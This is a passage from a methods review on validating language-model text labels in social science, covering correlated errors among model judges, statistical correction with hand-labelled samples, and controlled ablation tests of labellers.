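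Without suggestions, a majority of the workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81 to 87% with suggestions, depending on how they were presented. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although GPT-4's labels were the same. The substantive results also changed. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination decisions in the unaided labels, with 4 cases, but had 19 when workers saw the suggestions.

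The workers who saw suggestions were still paying attention. They failed attention questions no more often than the unaided group, felt more confident, and took longer per excerpt, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Some suggestions may have reminded them of labels they would otherwise have overlooked, and the unaided labels were not a reliable standard, since agreement among the workers was low to moderate. But even if the assisted labels were better, the 0.79 would not be an independent measure of GPT-4's performance. Agreement among the reviewers has the same problem, because they all saw the same suggestions. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the form highlighted them.

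Schroeder and colleagues studied crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and say that experts may defer less. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small contrary case, in which two people labelled emotions in short texts. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. This is limited evidence, since it comes from only two people and a first round of 40 texts.

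People can keep most of the benefit by labelling each text before seeing the model's answer, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). There, the model's answers still revealed clues that people had missed, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. This order saves no labour on the texts it covers, but it leaves a set of human labels that the model did not influence.

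### A second model as reviewer

Asking another model to review the labels is cheaper than asking people, but it works less well when the two models make the same mistakes. The evidence is that models' mistakes overlap far more than they would if they were independent. Two models that were each independently wrong on 10% of texts would both be wrong on only 1%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, in which most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from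 different companies. This weakens the case for having one leading model check another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who don't know the answer would also converge on them. The studies of model judges get closer to what a researcher needs to know, which is how much a panel's agreement is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, a common estimate of the number of independent judges they amount to is

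$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data, both use this formula. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same kind of correlation among ten judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
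| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.36, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Many of the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were the same model with different prompts, or closely related models. Error correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding the same model with a new prompt.

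A panel may still be worth using, as the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. On the Colombian legal questions, however, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of those questions, at least one model had the right answer. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure the shared errors and choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

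Switching to another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, shared training, unwritten scoring conventions, and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not show which were responsible.

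Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model's departure from a human label shouldn't be assumed to be an error, because the text or the codebook is often ambiguous. They propose running several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. This seems a good use of reviewers' time, since in their data models disagreed most on texts that also divided people. But it can't find texts to which all the models give the same wrong label. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges missed the reference label on 5.1% of items. Some of those reference labels may be wrong, given the error rates that Nahum and colleagues found in public datasets. The rest are model errors that looking for disagreement would not find. Such errors seem likely to be more common when a codebook departs from everyday usage, as ACLED's does on strikes.

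Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend examining which texts each model gets wrong and whether the models make the same errors, since a model's F1 score can stay stable while its errors shift to different texts. This check also requires human labels.

### Rebuilding the text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a check that uses only models, for cases where no trustworthy human labels exist. The premise is that if a label captures something important about a text, a model given that label should be able to write a similar text.

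Suppose Claude labels a passage from a bank's annual report "negative". The same model then writes 100 passages meant to be negative, using a prompt that describes the original's topic, style and length. A separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates the original's average similarity to the 100 new ones. To set the pass mark, Hansen repeats the calculation with generated passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original's score falls in the lowest 5% of those results. In this example the score was 0.623 and the pass mark was 0.620, so the label passed narrowly.

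Using a model to check itself is circular, and Hansen adds two conditions to limit the problem. The first, annotation backtranslation, has the model write texts from a label and then label those texts. It must recover the original label at least 90% of the time in these experiments. The second, separation, requires that texts written from different labels are not similar. If either condition fails, the check gives no verdict.

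In the backtranslation condition, Claude recovered its own labels 99 to 100% of the time on a three-point sentiment scale. On a five-point scale, it recovered "mostly negative" only 5% and 7% of the time for the two passages it had given that label. A researcher who sees this result should drop the five-point scale, and the check requires no human labels.

The separation test looks much weaker. As Hansen describes it, the threshold comes from repeating the same comparison between the two labels with newly generated texts, so the result should fall below the threshold about 95% of the time whether or not the two sets of texts differ. The sentiment results are consistent with this problem. In one case, the texts written as "negative" and "mostly negative" counted as separate even though their average similarity was 0.639, higher than the 0.620 that the real passage scored against texts written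 from its own label.

Hansen also applied the full procedure to two samples of 100 sentences from financial news. Where human coders had agreed with each other, 82% of Claude's labels passed and 92% matched the human label. Where the coders had disagreed more, 68% passed and 65% matched. When Claude had labeled a sentence positive and people had labeled it neutral, Claude's label passed about half the time. Hansen interprets some of these cases as the model detecting financial implications that people had missed. That could be true, but the same model produced both the labels and the texts used to validate them.

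According to Hansen, an error can go undetected only if the model confuses two labels when reading and makes exactly the opposite confusion when writing, so that the mistakes cancel out. Hansen considers this very unlikely. But a wrong definition could also go undetected, without any such coincidence. Suppose the model treats strikes as protests. It labels the dock story PROTEST, and when asked for protest stories it writes some about strikes. It labels those PROTEST as well, and they resemble the original. Hansen defends the method partly because a model reads and writes with the same learned representations, but for the same reason a wrong definition would affect both steps. Passing the check shows that the model uses a label consistently when reading and writing, which is a form of reliability.

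### Right labels for the wrong reasons

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) makes the general argument behind several of these limits. Agreement between a model and people shows reliability, meaning that they are interchangeable as coders. Validity requires that the label come from the features that define the concept. A model could instead rely on a surface feature that usually accompanies the concept, such as words about harm when the concept is moral concern for someone who suffers. As long as the surface feature and the concept occur together, agreement will be high, and an agreement score cannot show which one the model used. A fact-check has a similar limit, because a label the model took from memory is usually true and would pass.

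People can rely on the wrong feature too. Pita's example is a study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were to each other. The study also had an independent outcome, whether the pair exchanged contact details. The model's and raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both had apparently treated negation (words such as "no" and "not") as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations, and they agreed partly because they shared this mistake.

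The example shows that shared mistakes happen, but the task differed from ordinary labelling. It was to predict what people did later, and a transcript may contain little information about that. Most researchers would also reject labels with a correlation of only 0.35. High agreement between labels made on the wrong basis would be more worrying, but Pita has no clear example of this for a social science concept. An agreement check would catch some of the other failures in the article. For instance, the best model had an F1 of 0.25 when judging whether a text appeals to respect for authority, compared with 0.67 for the best human coder.

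Pita's remedy, grain calibration, breaks the concept into small yes-or-no questions taken from its definition. The model answers each one and quotes the words that justify the answer, and an explicit formula combines the answers into a label. For PROTEST the questions might be whether three or more people took part, whether they demonstrated in public and in person, and whether they refrained from violence. In the Port Ellery story the model should find no words showing a demonstration, so the formula would return OTHER.

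For a simple present-or-absent concept, the formula is a logistic regression that is fitted to human labels and gives each question a weight. The researcher compares the weights with the definition. If the question about a demonstration has a weight near zero, the question or the breakdown needs revision, even if agreement is good. The researcher revises it, fits the formula again, and repeats this until the definition justifies every weight.

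This would make errors much easier to trace. But because the weights come from human labels, they will reflect any shortcut the coders took. If the coders filed strikes under PROTEST, the question about demonstrations will get a low weight even if the model answers it perfectly. Pita accepts that such a pattern could point to a fault in the coders or in the model, and says that deciding between them requires independent reasons to trust the questions. A genuine quotation also doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on the quoted words.

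Grain calibration is so far a proposal. Pita's article contains no original data and leaves the full demonstration, on moral concepts such as care, to a later paper. The closest evidence it cites is from Matz and colleagues, where breaking the task into parts after the fact roughly doubled the variance that the model's predictions explained. This result is encouraging for accuracy, but it does not test whether the weights can reveal that a labeller gives correct labels for the wrong reasons.

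## The case for correcting estimates with a hand-labelled sample

Most researchers who label a large corpus want a rate, a difference between groups or a regression coefficient, and these can be accurate even if many of the labels are wrong. Supporters of statistical correction therefore measure the labeller's mistakes on a random hand-labelled sample and remove their effect from the final estimate. An agreement score can't replace this correction, because how much the mistakes distort the estimate depends on which texts the labeller gets wrong.

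### A gap that does not exist

Suppose a researcher compares how often two newspapers report protests, using 1,000 articles from each. In both papers, 300 articles report a protest as the codebook defines it. The labeller finds 90% of these in each paper. It also mistakes some strike stories for protests, and the second paper covers strikes more heavily. As a result, the false-positive rate (the share of other articles that it labels PROTEST) is 5% in the first paper and 15% in the second. The measured rates are

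$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.305$$

$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.375$$

The labels are 90% accurate overall, but the researcher finds a gap of 7 percentage points where there is none. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 11.1 points, so the gap is statistically significant. Collecting more articles would make this false result look more certain. With 100,000 articles from each paper, the estimate would still be 7 points, but the margin of error would be only 0.4 points.

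This is differential error, meaning the error rate differs between the groups being compared. If the false-positive rate had been 10% in both papers, both measured rates would have been 34%. But equal error rates still shrink real differences. That labeller would measure true rates of 30% and 40% as 34% and 42%.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated the same problem with 10,000 patient records. Labellers checked the records for side effects of a drug. The drug's true effect, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0. A labeller with random errors and 85% accuracy gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy gave estimates further from the true value, 0.37 and 1.43, because one missed more side effects among treated patients and the other missed more among untreated ones.

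### How the correction works

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a correction called design-based supervised learning. The researcher gives each article a known chance, π, of going to a human coder. Let *R* be 1 if the article goes to the coder and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Ŷ* be the labeller's answer (1 for PROTEST, 0 for anything else) and *Y* the coder's. The corrected value is

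$$\tilde{Y} = \hat{Y} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - \hat{Y}).$$

With π at 0.2, the coder labels about 200 articles from each paper by hand. An article keeps the labeller's answer if nobody checks it or if the coder agrees. A false alarm that the coder catches gets the value 1 + 5(0 − 1) = −4, and a missed protest that the coder catches gets 0 + 5(1 − 0) = 5. Each mistake the coder catches counts five times because the coder catches only about one in five.

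The average of the corrected values is meaningful, even though a value of −4 makes no sense as a label for one article. In the second paper, the coder would on average catch 21 of the 105 false alarms and 6 of the 30 missed protests. This corrects the labeller's count of 375 to 375 + 5(6 − 21) = 300, which is the true number. In the first paper, the coder would catch about 7 false alarms and 6 missed protests, so 305 becomes 305 + 5(6 − 7) = 300.

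This works on average however bad the labeller is. For any one article, *Y* and *Ŷ* are fixed and only *R* is random, so the expected corrected value is

$$(1-\pi)\,\hat{Y} + \pi\left[\hat{Y} + \frac{Y-\hat{Y}}{\pi}\right] = Y.$$

The labeller's answer cancels out, so even labels assigned by coin toss would give the right average. The researcher then runs the planned analysis on the corrected values, and Egami and colleagues prove that in large samples the regression coefficients and confidence intervals are valid too. The chance π can also vary between articles. A researcher could send strike stories to the coder more often, as long as every article has some chance of being sent and the researcher records that chance.

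The cost is a wider interval. Each corrected value has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \text{error rate},$$

so both a poor labeller and a small hand-labelled sample add noise. For the two newspapers, the margins work out as follows.

| Labels used | Average estimated gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller only | 7 points | ± 4.1 |
| 200 hand labels per paper, no labeller | 0 | ± 9.0 |
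| Labeller, corrected with 200 hand labels per paper | 0 | ± 6.8 |
| All 2,000 articles labelled by hand | 0 | ± 4.0 |

The corrected estimate of the gap is right on average, and using the labeller's answers makes the interval narrower than the hand labels alone would. But a real gap of 5 points would usually go undetected. Adding more articles would barely help, because with 100,000 per paper and the same 200 hand labels, the margin of error would still be about 6 points.

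In this simple form, the labeller's answers narrow the interval only if its error rate is below the variance of the true labels, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a category covering a share *p* of the texts. If the category covers 30% of the texts, the limit is 21%, which is easy to meet. If it covers 5%, the limit is 4.75%. A labeller that finds 90% of true cases and has a false-positive rate of 5% would then mislabel 5.25% of the texts. Although this labeller is almost 95% accurate, the researcher would get a slightly narrower interval by using the hand labels alone.

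Egami and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training a second, conventional model on the hand-labelled texts and using its predictions as *Ŷ* instead of the raw labels. This model predicts the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text. If the language model's labels are poor, the second model learns to give them less weight. The proof requires that a text's own hand label not influence its prediction, so they split the data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

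### The original tests

Egami and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 US Congress bills that trained coders had sorted by topic. They analysed how whether a bill was about the economy related to its sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. Only the corrected estimates and those from hand labels alone had low bias and valid confidence intervals. When the sample had equal numbers of bills on the economy and on other topics, the corrected estimates had 14% less error than those from hand labels alone, and 31% less when the prompt for the language model (GPT-3) included five examples.

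They also estimated how common each category was in 17 other datasets, using an older open model, Flan-UL2, and 100 hand labels from about 500 texts. The table gives three of the results. Coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true value, and the error columns give the typical (root mean squared) error in percentage points.

| Task | Model accuracy | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Error, uncorrected | Error, hand labels only | Error, corrected |
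|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On toxicity, the model's labels were so poor that they added almost nothing to the 100 hand labels, but they did no harm. The case for correction is weaker on emotion, where the uncorrected estimates were typically closer to the truth. But the uncorrected intervals still missed the true value a third of the time, and a researcher without hand labels couldn't have known whether the task was more like emotion or toxicity.

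### Prediction-powered and confidence-driven inference

A closely related method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It averages the model's labels over the large unchecked set, and subtracts the model's average error on a smaller hand-labelled set:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{Y}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat{Y}_j - Y_j).$$

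For the second newspaper, this gives 0.375 − 0.075 = 0.30. The idea is older than language models, and Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to a standard estimator in survey sampling. The basic form of their method assumes that the hand-labelled texts are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and it uses the model's predictions as they are. Egami and colleagues' method allows some texts to be more likely than others to be chosen for hand-labelling, and it adds the second model.

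Later versions multiply the model's labels by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ keeps the variance no higher than with hand labels alone. For the 5% category, a λ of about 0.5 would make the interval up to 23% narrower than with hand labels alone.

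Confidence-driven inference changes which texts people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to label each text and then state the probability that its label was correct. As hand labels came in, they trained a small model to predict GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence, and sent texts with a higher predicted error to people more often. Dividing by π keeps the estimate unbiased, as before, and λ limits the harm from bad labels.

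Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on politeness in online requests, headlines about global warming and political bias in news articles, with 500 hand labels for each. The five estimates were as precise as they would have been with 30% to 319% more hand labels. A simpler version, in which every text was equally likely to be hand-labelled and λ was fixed at 1, was equivalent to having 14% to 61% more hand labels for three of the estimates, but 8% and 17% fewer for the other two. They present this version as Egami and colleagues' method, but they describe it as using the raw labels without the second model, so its results may understate how well the full method would do.

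Their results for uncorrected labels again show that agreement with people is a poor guide to whether an estimate is right. GPT-4o agreed best with people on the global warming headlines, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet its labels suggested that headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree that warming is a serious concern, when the human labels showed the opposite. None of the 100 uncorrected intervals contained the right value.

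The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If the model labels strikes as protests with 99% confidence, people will check few of those articles, and each one they check will get a very large weight. The estimate is still right on average, but it can vary widely from sample to sample. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that poor confidence scores could make the result less accurate than hand labels alone, which qualifies the guarantee in their abstract. Choosing λ well protects against bad labels but does not make up for a poor selection of texts to check.

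### When errors bias a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a researcher can safely skip the correction. To be safe for every research question, the labels would have to match the researcher's own measurement on every text. For a single regression, the condition is weaker. If the label is the outcome, the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the labeller's errors on the explanatory variables. In the newspaper example, the labeller overcounts protests by 0.5 points in the first newspaper and 7.5 in the second, which produces the false gap of 7 points.

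To correct the estimates, the researcher regresses the labels on the explanatory variables in the main sample, regresses the label errors on the same variables in the hand-labelled sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (The formula printed in the December 2025 version has a plus sign, but the text correctly says to subtract.) The bias is more complicated when the label is an explanatory variable, for example when a researcher asks whether protest stories attract more readers. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the R packages dsl and pspa can correct both outcomes and explanatory variables, while ipd corrects only outcomes.

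Ludwig and colleagues also consider contamination, which they call leakage. They show that drawing the texts at random from the population of interest removes this source of bias from estimates of a rate or a coefficient.

They tested the correction on repeated draws of 5,000 congressional bills, revealing the human topic labels for 250 bills in each draw. For each model, the table gives the coverage of 95% intervals in the median analysis, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

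| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% (38%) | 93% (91%) |
| GPT-4o | 92% (64%) | 93% (90%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% (59%) | 93% (90%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% (39%) | 93% (91%) |

Uncorrected labels were often adequate, but in the worst analyses even the intervals computed from GPT-4o's labels missed the true value more than a third of the time. The corrected estimates were more precise than estimates from the 250 hand labels alone in every combination of topic, variable, model and prompt. Results were similar with 125 hand labels.

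Correction also leaves researchers less room to choose a model or prompt for the result it gives. When Ludwig and colleagues labelled financial headlines with five models and nine prompts, the estimated link between good news and a company's return over the next ten days ranged from about −1.6 to 1.2 (5th to 95th percentile). After correction, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity. The corrected estimates still differ by chance, so a determined researcher could pick a favourable one.

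### Wrong, missing or too few hand labels

All these methods treat the coder's label as the truth. Suppose the coders find every real protest but forget that the codebook excludes strikes, so they label the same strike stories PROTEST as the labeller did. The correction would then produce rates of 33.5% and 40.5%, and the false gap of 7 points would remain.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem with 50,000 texts. Two coders labelled 10% of the texts and tended to make mistakes on the same difficult ones. When the coders' combined labels were treated as correct, the usual correction badly underestimated a true coefficient of 1, and none of its intervals in 1,000 runs contained that value. Chew and Williams propose having an expert review a random part of the hand-labelled sample. They use the expert's labels to correct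 the coders' labels, then use the result to correct the language model's labels. With both corrections, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. In two of the three scenarios, using the coders' labels as well as the expert's made the estimates clearly more accurate than using the expert's alone. In the hardest scenario, which had weak labels and few expert reviews, it made almost no difference.

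Chew and Williams suggest hand-labelling 10 to 20% of the texts and sending 10 to 25% of those to the expert. They recommend sending mostly texts on which the coders disagree, but including some on which they agree. An expert who saw only disagreements would never see a strike story that both coders had marked as PROTEST. The method still depends on the expert being right and on there being a right answer. The second condition is doubtful for some of the vague concepts in the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues re-labelled.

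*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining at least three imperfect labellers instead of using trusted labels. This would save much work but, like a panel of model reviewers, it can't detect an error that all the labellers share. Ludwig and colleagues are sceptical of this general approach because language models' errors are correlated.

The hand-labelled texts must also be a random sample with known chances of selection. If coders skip the articles they find ambiguous, the remaining hand labels no longer represent the corpus. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when labels are missing for reasons related to the answer, every method gives biased estimates, including one that uses only the hand labels. They also warn against double-dipping, or using the same labels to train the model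 and to correct it. This makes the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Revising a prompt until it does well on the hand-labelled texts and then using those texts for the correction carries the same risk.

The number of hand labels needed depends on the size of the effect and the quality of the labeller. For a margin of 5 points, the newspaper comparison would need about 460 hand labels per paper, compared with about 650 without the labeller. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for such calculations. Keeping the probabilities the model assigns to each label, instead of only the most likely label, can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can materially affect the precision of the corrected estimates. With too few hand labels, researchers miss real effects, and *Large Language Model Hacking*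 (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that this problem could be large.

Rare errors are especially hard to correct this way. About half of all random samples of 200 would contain none of the 340 invented labels in the earlier corpus of 100,000 articles, so the correction would remove nothing. In the other samples, each invented label would count as 500. The corrected estimate is right on average over all possible samples, but a researcher has only one, and the usual formula for the interval is unreliable when the sample contains so few errors.

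### Individual labels and new corpora

A correction fixes the estimate but not the individual labels, so it doesn't help someone who needs the right answer for a particular text, such as a moderator deciding whether to remove a post. Egami and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with cases where a researcher wants to draw conclusions about texts that were not available for sampling.

That second limitation matters because the correction measures how much the labeller overcounts, but not why. The researcher learns that the second newspaper's rate is 7.5 points too high, but would have to read the false alarms, or test the labeller directly, to find out that strikes are responsible. Suppose a long dock strike the following year raises the first paper's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. The old correction would subtract half a point instead of the 7.5 now needed, and the researcher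 would need a new hand-labelled sample to notice the error.

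## The case for controlled ablation, and its limits

To find out whether mentions of strikes caused the second newspaper's false alarms, the researcher can edit the articles and run the labeller again. Suppose the researcher removes every mention of a strike from 100 articles wrongly marked PROTEST, and 70 of them lose the label. Some would have lost it on a second run even without an edit, because the labeller is partly random and the researcher chose articles it had got wrong. The researcher therefore also makes a control version of each article by deleting an equally long passage unrelated to strikes. If 10 of the control versions lose the label, the mentions of strikes account for about 60 of the 70 changes.

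Controlled ablation treats the labeller as the subject of an experiment. The researcher states in advance how the label should respond, changes one component of the input, compares the result with a matched control, and counts how often the prediction holds. The prediction has to come first because almost any response can look reasonable in hindsight.

The component can be part of the text or the prompt. The predictions for the Port Ellery story, whose correct label is OTHER, might be as follows.

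| Change | Correct label afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete both sentences about the strike | cannot determine |
| Add "About 200 of them marched peacefully through the town with banners" | PROTEST |
| Rewrite the definition of PROTEST to include all strikes | PROTEST |
| Rename the town Port Maren | OTHER |
| List the label definitions in reverse order | OTHER |

The first three changes should alter the label, and the last two, which are invariance tests, should not. A researcher needs both kinds, because a labeller that always answered OTHER would pass every invariance test, while one that switched labels after any change might do well on the first three.

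In machine learning, "ablation" often means removing part of a model or of its training. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for using language models in psychology, uses the word for removing or modifying model components. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, remove parts of both the input and the training. They delete the sentences that a fact-checking model cites, to test whether its verdict depends on them. Separately, they leave out parts of their own training method, to see which parts improve the model and so where its behaviour came from. Removing part of a codebook changes the input, as deleting cited sentences does. Halterman and Keith keep the parts of each codebook entry separate, partly so that researchers can remove one at a time.

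### The paired design

For each text *i*, the researcher prepares one version with the component of interest and one control version. Let *Yᵢ*(1) be 1 if the labeller gives the first version an unsupported label and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Yᵢ*(0) be the same for the control. The effect of the component is the average difference over the *n* pairs:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right].$$

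In a drug trial, each patient usually gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. A labeller can label both versions of a text, as long as it does so in separate sessions so that the first answer can't influence the second.

Suppose a researcher uses 400 short texts to test whether a labeller answers from memory instead of from the text. Each text has two versions, one naming a famous person and the other naming someone unknown. Neither version mentions the person's occupation, so the right answer is always "cannot determine", but the labeller gives an occupation for 60 of the famous names and 4 of the unknown ones.

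| | Control name: occupation | Control name: cannot determine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Famous name: occupation** | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| **Famous name: cannot determine** | 2 | 338 | 340 |
| **Total** | 4 | 396 | 400 |

The effect is (58 − 2)/400, or 14 percentage points, which is also the difference between 15% and 1%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain it. If the name made no difference, the 60 pairs with different labels should split about evenly, with 30 going each way. With *b* = 58 pairs going one way and *c* = 2 going the other, the test statistic is

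$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{56^2}{60} \approx 52.3.$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 52.3 or more has a probability far below one in a billion if the name has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 10.5 to 17.5 points.

The 340 pairs with matching labels do not affect the test statistic. When few pairs differ, the researcher should use an exact version of the test, which treats each differing pair as a coin toss. Six pairs that all differ in the same direction are then enough for significance (*p* ≈ 0.03), but five are not (*p* ≈ 0.06). If a labeller supplied an occupation for 17% of the famous names and none of the control names, a test of only 50 pairs would therefore give a significant result about 87% of the time.

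Pairing barely narrows the interval in this example. The margin is 3.5 points, and it would be 3.6 if the researcher treated the two sets of texts as separate samples. Pairing helps more when the labeller makes many of the same errors on both versions of a text. If the labeller had also supplied an occupation for both versions of another 156 texts, the effect would still be 14 points with a margin of 3.5, but the unpaired margin would be 6.8.

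McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs consist of 40 famous names in ten texts each, the labeller's familiarity with one person affects ten pairs, and the interval above is probably too narrow. To account for this, Wang and Song keep all the texts about one public figure together when they resample their data to calculate intervals.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

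The idea is older than today's labellers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied models that predict whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by checking that the first sentence contains all the words of the second, but the same shortcut would wrongly predict that the first sentence also implies "The actor was paid by the judge". In a standard training set of almost 393,000 examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. Training on such data would do little to correct a model that relied on the shortcut, and a test drawn from the same kind of data would hardly expose the problem.

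They therefore generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In half of them, the shortcut or a narrower version of it gave the wrong answer. Four models, including BERT, a leading model at the time, were almost always right when the shortcut worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it failed. Guessing would have given 50%, and BERT had scored 84% on the ordinary test. The new sentences were harder for people too, but crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the shortcut worked (75%) or failed (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' low accuracy when it failed.

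*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of testing into a general method called CheckList. It has three types of test: simple cases with known answers, changes that should leave the output unchanged, and changes that should shift it in a known direction. The second and third types compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled texts. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive, but it noticeably raised the score from Google's commercial model in 34.6% of cases. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of real film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of simple cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models.

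These models are old, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. But for current models too, a shortcut's presence in the data doesn't show whether a particular model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the same training set for surface patterns that went with a label, then edited the patterns out and measured whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, including word overlap. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six and was unaffected by the patterns that BERT had learned to associate with contradiction.

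### What the edits make possible

In an ablation, the researcher either builds the text so that the codebook allows only one answer or predicts only that two answers should match, so the test doesn't require trusting coders as a hand-labelled sample does. Halterman and Keith recommend running tests that need no reference labels at the start of a project, before paying for hand-labelling, because the results can help a researcher choose a model or decide to train one.

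Ablation also lets researchers produce many examples of a rare case. McCoy and colleagues had 261 examples that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut, and they generated 15,000 that contradicted it or a narrower version of it. Similarly, a random sample of articles may contain very few silent texts, but a researcher can write as many as needed.

The greatest advantage of controlled ablation is that it can separate causes that normally occur together. The name PROTEST and its definition usually lead to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the labeller used. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) swaps the definitions between labels, so that the name and the definition lead to different answers. This tests whether a model will accept a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it respects a slightly narrower definition.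 Similarly, deleting the words that a labeller quotes as evidence and rerunning it would help to show whether the label depended on them.

Even teams that test their models carefully can miss bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team whose commercial sentiment model had already been through many rounds of testing and repair. The team tried about 20 new tests and found many bugs it had not known about.

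### When an edit changes more than intended

An edit meant to change one thing in a text also changes the wording, and a model may react to that. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of gender bias.

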